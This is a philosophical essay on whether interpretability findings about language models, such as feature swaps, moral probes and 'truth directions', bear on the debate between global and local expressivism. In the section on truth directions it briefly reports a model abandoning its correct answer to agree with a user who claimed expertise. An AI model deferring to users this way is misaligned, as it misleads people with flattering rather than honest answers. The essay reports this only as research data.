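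The stronger formula can't be what Price means either, since global expressivists mention a causal link to red things when they explain "red". A claim between the two is that tracking might help explain how people use some words, even though what a word refers to never *consists* in what it tracks. This claim is stronger than the repaired conclusion but compatible with what global expressivists say about "red". Gibbard rejects it, so it is a point on which the two sides disagree.

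### "London" and "Londres"

Gibbard calls himself a minimalist about truth, but he thinks minimalism has a gap. English speakers can learn from it that "Snow is white" is true if snow is white, but to learn when a French speaker's "La neige est blanche" is true, they also need to know that the French sentence means that snow is white.

Gibbard concludes that minimalists about truth still need a substantial relation between words, and that this relation is co-reference rather than sameness of meaning. When Pierre says "Je suis français", he says something true. "I'm French" has the same meaning, but it would be false if Gibbard said it. To work out that Pierre's sentence is true, Gibbard needs to know that "je", when Pierre uses it, refers to the same person as Gibbard's word "Pierre".

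He explains this relation differently for different vocabularies. "London" and "Londres" co-refer because both track London. He uses "denoting" for reference in the general sense that applies to ethical words too, and he thinks that for words about the natural world, denoting is tracking. "Good" and "bon" co-refer because they have corresponding roles in expressing favour. Someone who disagrees with "Hitler is good" disagrees in the same way with "Hitler est bon", because in both cases they disagree with favouring Hitler. An expressivist can't explain the co-reference of "good" and "bon" by saying that both words track goodness.

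This view is based on the simplest kind of representation. When we look at a draughts board and see where the pieces are, our thoughts correspond to their layout, and Gibbard thinks this correspondence gives the thoughts their content. Good science extends this sort of thinking to things that are harder to see. Ethical thinking has some of the same internal structure, but it has no layout to match.

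Price replies that Gibbard's explanation already works for both cases. "Good" and "bon" co-refer because the same rule governs how people use them, and so do "London" and "Londres". The explanation doesn't need to mention tracking in the second case. One could object that the rule for using "London" must involve tracking, since people learn to say "This is London" when they are in London. Price accepts that a rule can involve tracking, as Michael Williams's rule for "red" does, but he doesn't think this turns the causal link into reference.

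But having the same rule of use can't fully explain why two words co-refer. "Je" said by Pierre and "Pierre" said by Gibbard refer to the same man, even though the rules for using them are very different. Anyone can use "je" to refer to themselves, but most people can't use "Pierre" that way. So Price's formula works well for "London" and "Londres" but not for the example Gibbard used to show why co-reference matters.

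Price's second reply handles this example better. He thinks an expressivist about "denotes" should ask what people are doing when they say that a word denotes something, rather than what denoting is. Moral expressivists take the same approach when they ask what people are doing when they call something wrong. Gibbard himself says that people who treat two terms as co-referring are willing to substitute one for the other. Someone who hears Pierre say "Je suis français" and concludes that Pierre is French is substituting "Pierre" for "je". We can explain what this person is doing without first saying what makes the two words refer to the same man.

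Gibbard could answer that some substitutions are correct and others aren't, and that "London" is a correct substitute for "Londres" because both words track the same city. He ends his argument in a similar way, claiming that tracking counts as denoting because whether we may substitute one term for another depends on what they track. Price responds with a parallel argument about expressing. According to an emotivist, whether we may substitute "bon" for "good" depends on what attitude the two words express, but it doesn't follow that denoting something is the same as expressing an attitude. So the fact that substitution depends on tracking isn't enough to show that denoting is tracking.

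This is a good objection to Gibbard's argument, but his conclusion could still be true. He might also offer it as a recommendation about how to use the word "denotes" in talk about nature. Price thinks this would be reckless, because nobody knows what we will learn about tracking once the science is mature. He borrows a point from the philosopher Stephen Stich about whether beliefs exist. If the answer depended on whether the word "belief" refers to anything, we would first have to settle on a theory of reference, which might never happen. Stich recommended asking directly whether there are beliefs. If denoting were tracking, questions about what ordinary words denote would likewise have to wait for a mature science of tracking.

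Distinguishing the two notions also separates the puzzle about the frog and the flies from a similar one about words. In Quine's example, a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and wonders whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Price treats this as a question about how to interpret a speaker, whereas the frog puzzle is about how an animal keeps track of its surroundings, and he sees no reason to expect the same solution to both.

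### Blackburn's resistance

Blackburn objects to making expressivism global because explaining some words requires using them. To explain why people have moral language, one can describe how they praise and blame each other and what they gain by agreeing about it. This explanation mentions moral words but doesn't need to use them. An explanation of why people talk about trees does need to use the word "tree", because it has to describe people living among trees, seeing them and bumping into them. Philosophers call this the "no exit" problem. Blackburn says that an explanation that relies on trees to account for the word "tree" is "a victory for representationalism over pragmatism".

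Blackburn is also less of a minimalist than Price's external argument assumes. In later work he says that minimalism about truth leaves a lot to explain about the parts of a sentence, such as how its names refer to things. He concludes in 2012 that "An across-the-board deflationism is not possible". Zhu doesn't consider this a real change of mind because, on Zhu's reading, Blackburn never cared much which words a minimalist deflates, so long as some notion is left to distinguish talk about trees from talk about right and wrong.

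The no-exit problem would be fatal if global expressivists wanted to do for trees what Blackburn does for goodness. Blackburn starts from the difficulty of finding a place for goodness in the world that science describes, which philosophers call a *placement problem*, and trees don't have this problem. Zhu argues that global expressivists start instead from the idea that it was a mistake to explain meaning by word–world relations. They can therefore mention trees freely when they explain tree talk, as long as they treat the relation between trees and "tree" as a cause of what people say and not as what gives the word its content.

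Price also uses Kripke's problem about rules to argue that word–world relations can't settle a word's meaning on their own. The limited examples from which a person learns a word fit many different ways of using it in future, so Price concludes that speakers must also tend to extend the word to new cases in the same way and to correct each other. Blackburn replies that a community has only a limited number of past examples too, so adding people doesn't solve the problem. He imagines someone who has lived alone since birth, finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it. This person has a reliable technique and can make mistakes, although nobody else is there to agree or disagree.

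The castaway is a good example of correctness without a community, but the cube is an easy case because anyone can see when each side is a single colour. It is less clear what would show that someone had used a word correctly. Blackburn thinks a private system of classification could be judged by how well it predicts what happens next. That test might work for "tree" but would be harder to apply to "probably" or "wrong", and a local expressivist would want to distinguish these words in roughly the same way.

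### Whether the dispute is about anything

*What is Global Expressivism?* (Simpson, 2020) argues that the debate between local and global expressivists is "empty". It rejects most of the interpretations of global expressivism it considers, either as misreadings or as implausible. Price accepts that some terms vary with things in the environment, so denying this can't be what he means. It would be implausible to say that trees have no part in the best explanation of "tree". The remaining interpretation is that no general relation between language and the world explains meaning, which local expressivists already accept.

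Price found this verdict partly welcome, because he doesn't want his view to have a coherent alternative. But he thought it too generous to local expressivists, who in his opinion hadn't distinguished e-representation from i-representation. In a later article, Simpson replies that Blackburn and Gibbard had made the same distinction in other words by separating terms that track things from terms that don't. He also argues that calling the dispute verbal doesn't put the two sides on an equal footing. Price set out to show that local expressivism is incoherent, and if his arguments fail, local expressivists have no reason to change their position.

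Zhu thinks the dispute is real but that both sides obscure it by asking whether expressivism applies to all language or only some. In Zhu's view, they disagree about what comes first in an explanation of meaning. For Price and Brandom, words have meaning mainly because speakers try to reach agreement with each other. A causal link to red things matters to the meaning of "red" because speakers can use what they see as a reason for what they say. Blackburn holds that speakers sometimes agree with each other because each speaker's judgments already match the environment. When scientists settle a question by talking in a café, for him their agreement is worth something only because they have learned to run experiments and read the results.

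Zhu is right that this goes beyond terminology, but it is hard to say what makes one factor "primary" when both sides think both matter. Price and Gibbard are also closer than they may seem. Gibbard thinks tracking can explain some general features of reasoning. For example, an animal might see food go into one of two boxes, find the first box empty and go straight to the second. It would be behaving as if it had reasoned "It's in this one or that one; it isn't in this one; so it's in that one", although it has no language. Price calls Gibbard's suggestion interesting and says his own view can accommodate it. So they could agree that tracking came first in evolution and that some of the structure of reasoning comes from it, but they would still disagree about whether tracking ever determines a sentence's content.

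### What a counterexample would have to show

Defenders of global expressivism already expect many words to track things, so discovering that a word or a thought tracks something wouldn't count against their view. Discovering that tracking is necessary for using a word properly wouldn't count against it either. Michael Williams already accepts this for "red" when it is used in reports.

Global expressivism is a claim about all vocabularies, so a single vocabulary whose content can be explained before its use would refute it. If denoting is tracking for words about nature, a theory like Ruth Millikan's might be able to derive the content of "There's a rabbit" from the biological function of the states and signals involved, without first explaining how people use the sentence. Gibbard says he is "both a representationalist for some vocabulary and a global expressivist", but Price doubts that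 he can be both.

The theory would have to assign the right content in hard cases as well as easy ones. It should imply that someone who says "There's a rabbit" when they see a hare has made a mistake, and it should determine whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". It would also have to do this without relying on how speakers reason with the word, because otherwise a global expressivist could say that their use of the word determined its content. The theory could succeed for thoughts even if it failed for sentences. Global expressivism covers beliefs as well as the sentences that express them, so it would be false if the content of the belief that there is a rabbit in the garden came from what the belief tracks.

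The hardest part may be deciding what counts as use. In a thought experiment, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers, which people there call "water", has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have reasoned with the word in the same way, but Putnam concluded that they were talking about different liquids. This looks like a difference in reference without a difference in use. Price could reply that he counts speakers' circumstances as part of use, and that these differ because the liquids differ.

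That reply fits what he says elsewhere, but if global expressivists add to their description of use every relation that turns out to matter, nothing could count against their view. They can avoid this by saying in advance what a description of use may contain. It could include what usually prompts people to say a sentence, what they infer from it and how they correct each other, but not a relation that already determines what a word refers to. Putnam's example would then be a problem for them if the different liquids by themselves gave the word different references, but not if the difference depended on a shared practice of deferring to whatever the liquid turns out to be.

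## Whether findings inside networks count for or against global expressivism

When researchers exchanged a model's Texas features for California ones, its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Someone who had just read about global expressivism might take this as a refutation. The model names the right capital because a state inside it tracks where Dallas is, so representation seems to do the explaining after all. In steps:

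1. Networks produce apt assertions because their internal states track the world.
2. Whatever explains why a speaker makes an apt assertion fixes what the assertion says.
3. So what the internal states track fixes what the assertions say.
4. So representation is basic to the explanation of assertion, and global expressivism is false.

The claim that tracking explains apt assertions is true of at most some sentences. Nothing inside a network can vary with whether seven is prime, because seven is always prime, and a model that puts a town in roughly the right place may be tracking the local language and climate rather than the town's location. Even if the claim were true of every sentence, the argument would fail, because we can't reliably infer what an assertion means from what causes it.

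### One tracked fact, several stated facts

Suppose a state in a model tracks the fact that Paris is in France. This state could help explain why the model writes "Paris is in France", but also why it writes "Paris is not in Australia" and "Exactly one of Paris and Dortmund is in France". These sentences have different meanings, so the tracked fact can't fix the content of each.

Perhaps the full explanation does fix the content, since it also covers how the network handles "not" and "exactly one". But an account of how a speaker combines words and what the speaker infers from them is an account of use, and global expressivists already say that content comes from use.

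The tracked fact and the stated fact can also be entirely different. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Yuzuki Arai and Sho Tsugawa imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in a model's training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored". The model would presumably then say that apples are rainbow-colored, and the state behind this answer would track what people had written. The model's sentence is about apples, and it is false. If what the state tracks fixed the sentence's content, the sentence would instead mean that people write that apples are rainbow-colored, which is true in this scenario.

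A defender of teleosemantics could say that the state's function is to track the colour of apples and that it has failed to do so. That would give the right result, but it abandons the principle that causes fix content and relies instead on a theory of functions, which needs its own defence. It is also hard to see where this function would come from, since training rewarded the model for writing "rainbow-colored".

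The local expressivist doesn't need the principle either. Tracking could help to explain "tree", as Simpson argues, even if it doesn't help to explain "wrong". So the local expressivist can give up the conclusion that representation is basic to all assertion and conclude only that the best explanation of some vocabularies involves tracking. Writing out the explanations for two words helps to show whether networks support this.

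### "Green" and "wrong" for a language model

Michael Williams's explanation of "red" has inferential, epistemological and functional clauses. The table adapts it to a chatbot's use of "green" and "wrong". The entries for "wrong" are ones a moral expressivist might offer.

| Clause | "Green" | "Wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential | Allows the step from "it's lime green" to "it's green" and from there to "it's coloured"; rules out "it's red all over" | Allows the step from "lying is wrong" and "that was a lie" to "that was wrong"; rules out "there was nothing wrong with that" |
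| Epistemological | The model may call a thing green without argument when a photograph shows it or a text describes it as green, and should do so only if it is green | The model may call an act wrong when the description shows it to be, say, a lie or a theft, and should be able to give reasons |
| Functional | Passes on information about colour to people who can't look for themselves | Puts a verdict where people can accept or dispute it, which helps them to align their attitudes |

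Tracking enters the explanation of "green" through the epistemological clause. For a model that receives photographs, the clause is much like Williams's. A text-only model has nothing in view, so its reliability depends on the people who wrote the text. Let $M$ be the model's calling something green, $T$ the text's describing it as green, and $G$ its being green. If the model's only access to the thing is through the text, then

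$$P(G\mid M)=P(G\mid T)\,P(T\mid M)+P(G\mid \neg T)\,P(\neg T\mid M).$$

Suppose that writers are right 98% of the time when they call something green, that the text supports the model's statement 95% of the time, and that 10% of the things not described as green are green anyway. The model is then right about 94% of the time. If writers started calling red things green, so that they were right only 2% of the time, the model would be right only about 2% of the time, even though it handled text in the same way as before. So a text-only model can satisfy the clause, but only because the people who wrote the text satisfy it.

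This is a causal requirement on using "green" properly, and global expressivists can accept it, as they do for "red". Local expressivists will add that using "wrong" properly has no similar requirement. But the model does track something when it calls an act wrong. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained probes on the activations of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using matched pairs of actions, such as telling a supervisor truthfully that one is too sick to work and lying about being sick. The probes distinguished acceptable from unacceptable actions about 99% of the time.

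A moral expressivist need not be troubled by this. People disapprove of lying, so they apply "wrong" to lies, and a model that learned from them will follow the same pattern. The expressivist may be more interested in what happened when Kozlowski and colleagues told the model to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. They used the same probes on actions related to controversial topics such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. For actions they expected conservatives to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal instruction, depending on the type of probe, and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one. The actions hadn't changed, so the difference must have come from the viewpoint the model adopted.

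But the same thing happened with factual claims. When the model responded as a conservative, the median probability of "true" for controversial factual claims that liberals tend to accept fell well below 50%. Ordinary moral verdicts were as stable as ordinary factual claims. The effect therefore seems to occur with controversial claims, and it doesn't distinguish moral words from colour words.

In the table, they differ in whether a standard applies. A model that calls a red leaf green has broken the rule for "green", whatever role it is playing. The expressivist's entry for "wrong" has no rule that an act must have the property of wrongness to be called wrong. A moral realist would want to add one, and the 99% accuracy on ordinary actions would fit the realist's version equally well. The experiment can show what a model's verdicts vary with, but the result is compatible with both views.

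*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compares directions for six areas of morality in a small model, OLMo-2 1B, by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.26, about twenty times the figure for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the moral directions have something in common. A similar difficulty arises because moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged, and the comparison doesn't show whether the shared part concerns morality or emotion. This is a flaw for most purposes, but an emotivist might welcome either answer, since emotivists think moral words express emotional attitudes. However, a state that responds to the emotional charge of a text is very different from an attitude of the model's own.

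If models have no attitudes, the emotivist can't explain a model's use of "wrong" as an expression of disapproval. The table avoids this problem by describing what the verdict does for the people who read it. Price's broad notion of use allows this, but an expressivist who explains moral words only by the speaker's state of mind would have to say that the model borrows its moral vocabulary from people.

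### A direction for truth

People call sentences of every kind true. If networks turned out to have a single internal state for truth on all topics, that might look like evidence for a general relation between sentences and the world, and minimalists deny that there is such a relation.

Many researchers have reported that a linear probe can learn to tell true statements from false ones, and they call the direction it uses a *truth direction*. Bao and colleagues question whether all models have one, and more recent debate concerns how far such directions transfer. Researchers usually measure transfer by the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gets 0.

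Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes classified these sentences almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. But between the fourth and tenth layers they misclassified nearly all negated sentences, so they were probably detecting something about the wording. By the middle layers this problem was gone, and a probe for simple city sentences also worked on negations and on pairs of sentences joined by "and".

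Difficulty mattered more than topic. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on average on the sentences about cities. But Poulis and colleagues also tried sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on these, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The information was there, but it couldn't be read off along a direction that had worked on easier sentences. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the directions considerably, sometimes leaving the new ones nearly at right angles to the old.

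Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, covered a wider range of subjects: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But it failed, with AUROCs of about 0.55, when the model dropped its own answer to a science question and agreed with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a more general direction existed that training on one kind of statement hadn't found. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions that vary in generality, from ones that work for a single subject to ones that work nearly everywhere.

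If some direction is close to topic-neutral, the examples in the ethics category suggest what it might detect. One example is "I told the jury the correct information", which is labelled to show that the act is acceptable, not that anyone did it. A direction that groups this sentence with "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" may be detecting something more like approval than correspondence to the facts.

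Other results suggest the same thing. Under the political instructions, the classifications of controversial claims by Kozlowski and colleagues' fixed truth probes changed to match the viewpoint, while those of ordinary facts, which liberals and conservatives both accept, mostly stayed the same. If a probe detects whatever the model currently endorses, it should give similar scores to an honest answer and to one the model has adopted to please a user. The AUROC would then be close to 0.5, which is roughly what Ying and colleagues found. This score doesn't establish the explanation, because a probe that detected nothing relevant would also get about 0.5.

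### How a truth direction can arise

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation for why a model would develop such a direction. False statements tend to appear near other false statements. Among the event mentions that annotators were certain about in nearly 3,000 news articles, about 2% were false, but two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one false statement can therefore improve its predictions by raising the probability of more.

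They tested the idea with a one-layer transformer and an artificial language. Each training example paired a subject with an attribute, as in "Churchill's nationality" and "British", and then did the same for a second subject. With probability $\rho$ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first pair to find out how far to trust its memory for the second. If there are very many possible attributes, this saves

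$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits of prediction error. When half of the examples are correct, that is a full bit. When 99% are correct it is only about 0.08 bits, but even that was enough. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training, and around batch 7,500 its activations began to separate true examples from false ones along a line.

The "correct" attribute in this artificial language is just the one that occurs most often with a subject. Ravfogel and colleagues say that a truth direction can arise "without any built-in semantics". Nothing in the set-up connects "British" with a nationality or anything else in the world. In Arai and Tsugawa's story about apples, a direction that arose this way would classify "Apples are red" as false.

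Real models are more complicated, but they show some of the same behaviour. Llama-3-8B gave the right answer about four and a half times as much probability after true sentences as after two false ones. Moving its activations from false towards true tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after misleading sentences.

### Minimal truth or a real relation

A minimalist could say that we should expect to find a direction for what the model endorses, because a speaker who uses "true" to endorse claims on any subject needs some way to keep track of which claims to endorse. Someone who believes truth is a substantive relation can reply that endorsement isn't truth, so a direction for endorsement is no evidence about truth. Both responses are reasonable, and neither settles the dispute.

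Even if the direction followed the facts when most of the training text was wrong, that wouldn't settle the matter. The direction would be active for "Paris is in France" because Paris is in France, for "Seven is prime" because seven is prime, and so on for a very long list of sentences. The word "true" would let a researcher state the whole list at once, which is one of the jobs minimalists give it. To show that truth itself explained something, one would need a single relation that held between all these sentences and the world and played a part in how the network operates. Tracking, the obvious candidate, can't be that relation, because the number seven has no effect on anything and Frodo never existed.

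There is also some doubt about whether the model uses the most general truth directions to produce its answers. Ying and colleagues pushed activations in Llama-3.1-8B along different truth directions while the model processed right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. On average, directions specific to one subject raised the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by about 5%, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and using only factual questions may have favoured the specific directions. But if the result holds up, researchers could use the general direction to detect truth across many subjects even though it played little part in producing the model's answers. That would make it a poor candidate for a relation that explains what sentences mean.

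### Learning to assert from text

Global expressivists could also try to use language models as evidence for their view:

1. Text-only models have learned to make assertions.
2. They have learned this only from relations among words.
3. If relations among words are enough to learn from, then nobody needs relations between words and the world to explain what assertions mean.
4. So no vocabulary needs a representational explanation.

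Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that much of meaning comes from relations among concepts. Their best example is the postage stamp. If a country issued stamps made of clear glass, or tracked them entirely online, we would still recognise them as stamps, because we know that people pay for a stamp so that someone will deliver a letter. Nobody could have learned this from a list of all the things that are stamps. When credit cards appeared, people could see at once that they might buy stamps with them, because the idea of paying had changed and the idea of a stamp had changed with it. On this view, a model that has learned how stamps are connected with letters, payment and delivery has learned an important part of what "stamp" means.

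But Piantadosi and Hill's own view is closer to local than to global expressivism, because they treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others. They also explain that text is a good source of information about human concepts because those concepts produced it. One can work back from the text to the concepts, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. The comparison seems right, but it undermines the claim that models learn only from relations among words. The moon's movements are informative about gravity because gravity caused them, and text is informative about "green" partly because the people who wrote it had looked at green things.

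Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, make a related point about names. Suppose ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail isn't about anyone. Now suppose a student called Luke reads the same sentence in a very short article and texts it to a friend. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved this. Luke's only belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel, but the name he uses still refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

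A model trained on that article would be in much the same position as Luke, if it belongs to the same linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does. Either way, their example shows that training text, unlike a bare pattern such as the ants' trail, has a history that connects it to people and things. A model's success therefore doesn't show what someone could learn without those connections.

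Some models also develop their own internal states that track things, as the Othello network did for the discs on a board it never saw. The argument would have to show that such states contribute nothing to a model's mastery of assertion, which fluent output can't show.

Another question is whether models assert anything. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) examines bibliotechnism, the view that a model's text has meaning only derivatively, as the text in a photocopy does. The paper raises a difficulty for this view, since a model may use a new name to refer to something, and it can't have copied that use from anybody. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a 2022 survey in which language researchers disagreed about a related question. About half of those who took part thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial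 sense.

Even if models make assertions and learned to do so only from words, relations to the world may still be necessary for meaning, because how a speaker learned a word doesn't settle what gives it its meaning. Someone could learn the rules of cricket entirely from books, but an explanation of what "wicket" means would still mention the three stumps and two bails on the pitch.

### Can people's control over a model cut it off from the world?

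Arai and Tsugawa reach the anti-representationalist conclusion by a different route. They say that a text-only model has contact with the world only through its training text, people's ratings of its answers and its conversations with users. People can alter all three as they like, as the story about rainbow-colored apples illustrates. They conclude that nothing guarantees a representational relation between the model and the world, and that the model's notions of truth and reference belong inside the practice of conversation.

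The premise is true, but it is also true of a fuel gauge. A mechanic can wire the gauge to show "full" when the tank is empty, but a properly wired gauge still tracks the fuel. People can also deceive a child about apples. Tracking depends on how the system is actually connected, and most training text wasn't written or altered to mislead a model about apples.

They then recommend a consensus theory of truth for chatbots, on which the norms and feedback shared by models and people determine what is true. They connect their approach to Price's naturalism, which starts from human practices rather than the objects people talk about. But a consensus theory is quite different from the minimalism Price relies on. If everyone who rated the model's answers agreed that apples were rainbow-colored, the consensus theory would seem to make the claim true. A minimalist says only that "Apples are rainbow-colored"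 is true if apples are rainbow-colored, and they aren't. So even if language models fitted the consensus theory perfectly, that wouldn't be evidence for Price's view.

### Is inference without representation empty?

The philosopher Michael Kremer objects that inference without representation is empty. If sentences have meaning only through their connections with other sentences, it is hard to see how any of them could be about anything.

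*Rules and Meaning in Quantum Mechanics* (Toader 2023) makes a related worry more precise. Toader uses a problem that Rudolf Carnap raised for the view that rules of inference fix the meanings of logical words. Counting every sentence as true, including both "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green", breaks no ordinary rule of inference, because one breaks a rule only by going from true premises to an untrue conclusion. So the rules alone don't ensure that "not" turns a truth into a falsehood. Toader makes a similar charge of indeterminacy against Richard Healey's account of quantum mechanics, on which the concepts of physics get their content from their use in communication.

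A follower of Brandom can answer Carnap's problem by adding that "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green" are incompatible, which rules out counting everything as true. But this doesn't help with "green", because incompatibility is another relation among claims.

Language models illustrate the worry about "green". A model receives its text as code numbers, and it would learn the same pattern even if nobody had kept the list matching numbers to words. That pattern would still contain a lot of information. Piantadosi and Hill mention that researchers have aligned the word vectors of different languages well enough to translate between them without being told which words match. So relations among words can show that one code corresponds to the French "vert". But this only matches words with words, and if "vert" weren't already about a colour, the match wouldn't make the code about one.

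This is a serious objection to the idea that meaning consists only in relations among words. Arai and Tsugawa call that idea "hyper-inferentialism" and say that purely text-based models may fit it. Brandom's own inferentialism also includes the perceptual circumstances in which people apply words, as does Michael Williams's explanation of "red". Neither philosopher thinks the use of "green" is only a matter of inference, so the objection does not apply to them. Defending global expressivism with text-only models is also difficult, because if a model really had mastered "green" with no connection to green things, even through other people, that would be a reason to remove the epistemological clause from the explanation, which global expressivists want to keep.

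Kremer's supporters could say that the epistemological clause reintroduces representation. It does introduce a causal link to green things, which local expressivists count as representational. But the word "empty" suggests a stronger claim, that the link must already be a relation of reference before a word can mean anything. The worked example does not support this claim, because we could state the whole clause for "green" by saying when a model or a person should use the word, without saying what it refers to. The objection is even weaker for "wrong", because the word's connections with praise, blame and choice already give it a use outside the network of sentences.

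### Whether the levels ever meet

If tracking features don't refute global expressivism and fluent text doesn't support it, perhaps nothing about networks is relevant to it. Because features are parts of a mechanism and assertions are public acts, one might conclude that facts about the mechanism can never bear on what gives assertions their content. In that case, no experiment on networks could count against global expressivism.

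Findings about a network's features can bear on an explanation of what a sentence means, even though no list of features amounts to one. According to the table, a speaker who has mastered "green" can apply it reliably to green things. If researchers removed every state they could find in a model that varied with colour, and the model still described photographs as well as before, then either they missed something or the epistemological clause is wrong. Such experiments can also show which public abilities depend on the same state. In Anthropic's notes, for example, naming a colour and giving its code involve different green features. Global expressivism also covers thoughts as well as sentences, so a global expressivist can't leave everything inside a thinker to other fields.

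At the other extreme, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Pavlick argues that studying a model's representations should settle whether they have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. She may be right about the structure, but that doesn't tell us whether it explains the content of what the model writes, because Price and Gibbard could agree on every detail of the structure and still disagree about whether denoting is tracking.

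Some parts of expressivism are more exposed to evidence than others. Price describes it as a recipe with about five ingredients. One is a programme of explaining why creatures like us have a certain vocabulary and what it does in our practical lives. Another picks out the features of speakers that explain this, such as approval in the case of "good". These can turn out to be wrong. If people's moral verdicts, or a model's, proved to have nothing to do with anyone's approval or disapproval, the usual expressivist explanation of "wrong" would have to be abandoned. A further ingredient is the decision to begin with how people use words rather than with what the words are about. No single experiment could refute that decision, but it would start to look like a bad one if explanations that began elsewhere kept working better.

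Neural networks offer an unusually good way to test whether a theory of representation can assign the right contents without relying on how sentences are used. A theory like Ruth Millikan's derives a state's content from its history, and for animals most of that history is lost. Researchers who train their own network can record all of it. They could use the theory to assign contents to the network's states before looking at how the network uses any sentence, and then compare those contents with the mistakes that competent speakers find in the network's writing. They would rely on use only to check the contents the theory had assigned.

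A local expressivist should expect the theory to do well with "green" and badly with "wrong". Price should expect it to need facts about use even with "green". For instance, if training tied a state to both limes and the word "lime", the theory would need such facts to decide whether the state is about the colour, the fruit or what people say about them. If it got such cases right without those facts, it would be very hard to maintain that the content of "green" comes from its use.
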